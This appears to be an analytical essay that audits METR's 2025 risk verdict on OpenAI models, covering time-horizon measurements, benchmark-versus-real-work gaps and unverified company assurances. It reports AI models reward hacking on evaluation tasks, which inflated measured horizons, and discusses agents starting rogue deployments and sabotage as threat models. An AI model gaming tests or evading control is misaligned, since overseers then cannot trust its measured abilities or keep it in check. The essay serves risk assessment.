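The table shows time horizons on the new suite, under METR's usual rule that reward hacks count as failures.

| Model | Developer | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 2025 | 3 h 57 min |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min |
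| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | probably at least 16 h |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon rose 46%, from 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's report to 3 hours 57 minutes on the new suite. Raising the projected worst case by the same proportion gives nearly 20 hours. Using Opus 4.5's smaller rise instead gives about 15 hours. The measured time horizons of OpenAI's models were far below both figures. Some numbers in the table may predate METR's March 2026 statistical correction, but that correction lowered recent estimates, so applying it would only widen the margin.

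GPT-5.4 stays below METR's projected worst case whether reward hacks count as successes or failures. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for the model was roughly 13 hours, and it fell to about 6 only after people reviewed the runs and disqualified the hacks. The first estimate almost exactly matches the projected worst case, but the two aren't comparable because METR made the projection with hacks counted as failures. Counting them as successes raises the projection's starting point to 3 hours 50 minutes and its worst case to about 19 hours, even before any allowance for the new tasks.

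The rule for scoring reward hacks hardly mattered to the verdict in November, but within seven months it had become one of the most important assumptions in the method. In November METR identified 14 hacks in 385 runs, and the choice of whether to count them as failures changed the time horizon by about 40%. By March that choice more than doubled GPT-5.4's time horizon, and by June it made the difference between 11 hours and more than 270 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When hacks are counted as failures, OpenAI's time horizons were flat from December to March. It is hard to tell whether its models had stopped improving at these tasks or were increasingly cheating on ones they could have solved.

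The signpost never appeared in METR's published figures, but METR did not measure every model that could have triggered it. METR listed GPT-5.5 among the models for which it had no time horizon, although other evaluators had tested that model by the end of May.

METR's verdict covered only OpenAI, so it didn't apply to Anthropic's models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview exceeded the original figure of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Whether it exceeded the adjusted figure is unknown, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the new suite. Progress at the frontier surprised people who followed it closely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes forecasting in early 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, more than double the figure for the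 model before it. Applied to AI in general, METR's verdict would have had much less margin than it had for OpenAI alone.

### Real work still lags behind benchmarks

The gap between benchmarks and real work had not closed by November 2026, a year after the verdict. That month, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on work its own employees gave them than on the checkable tasks in METR's original suite (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Hong (2026), at Epoch AI, tried six models on tasks from the organization's own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

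*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons inferred from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had measured on internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam estimated the benchmark figures from a general index of capabilities instead of testing each model. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, which would make real work look harder for AI than it is. Even so, an error large enough to remove a 33-fold gap seems unlikely.

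There is good reason to expect some gap to persist. A researcher at METR points out that developers can train models on any kind of task that a computer can grade. To keep a computer-graded test from overstating models' abilities, evaluators would have to make it more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is difficult.

Since then, models have progressed rapidly on one side of that gap. According to Faisal, METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design evaluations for its staff to use, and that the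 staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving on this kind of task too. Faisal notes that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

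Public models have thus probably passed the 20 hours that METR considered safe, though on different tasks. They do not seem to have made researchers ten times as fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction, while people still set priorities and judge results. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's central estimate for Anthropic is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before. That does not measure researchers' speed, but it gives no sign of a tenfold gain. METR's judgment that 20 hours would not be enough to automate AI research therefore looks sound so far.

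The Hugging Face breach makes the evidence on rogue replication less reassuring. Breaking into one company falls far short of surviving independently, but METR expected agents to be weak at this sort of operation against real defenses.

### Nobody has confirmed the assurances

No public evidence seems to contradict OpenAI's five assurances, but nobody has published a check of them. METR (2026) records that OpenAI gave updated answers to METR's later questionnaire for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also now advises evaluators on getting the best performance from its models. Testers can use this advice to try the company's methods themselves, but it would not reveal a method that the company had withheld.

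The assurance about sabotage concerned a route to harm that the verdict left out. METR returned to a related question within the six months, when it studied rogue deployments inside four AI companies and found that agents could plausibly start a small one. This does not contradict the November verdict, which was about agents surviving independently of people, but it suggests that the choice of dangers belonged among the most important assumptions. None of the three signposts would have revealed a problem with that choice.

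### What the structured steps added

A careful reader of METR's report would have found the three main assumptions without a special procedure. METR warned in its summary about breaks in the trend, explained why it thought benchmarks overstated what models can do, and stated below its table that it had not verified the assurances. It also said it had not covered the danger of sabotage.

The structured steps were more useful for working out consequences. Asking whether each failed assumption would change the verdict, not just the score, led to the 26-hour projection. Defining a signpost drew attention to the limit of the task suite and the missing figure for how long a time horizon would be dangerous. A good statistician might have noticed all of this anyway, but it is easy to miss in a report whose checks all leave the conclusion unchanged.

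The audit steps would probably have handled reward hacking badly. Assumption-based planning sets aside assumptions whose failure would not change the plan, and by METR's own figures, the assumption about reward hacking was one of these. An auditor following the method would have dropped it in November 2025, shortly before it became critical. It would be sensible to keep a signpost for any assumption that is easy to monitor, even if it does not yet matter. For reward hacking, the signpost could be the share of runs in which a model cheats.

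Hindsight also makes this audit look better than it would have at the time. Good signposts are easy to choose when the later measurements are known, and an auditor in 2025 might have spent most of their effort on scaffolds or token budgets.

The verdict's apparent success is only weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound. If the chance of either danger appearing within six months was 1%, there was a 99% chance that neither would appear, compared with 90% if the risk was 10%. Six months without either danger therefore favors the lower figure by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. One case can illustrate how an audit works, but finding out whether audits help would take many verdicts, including some that turned out wrong.
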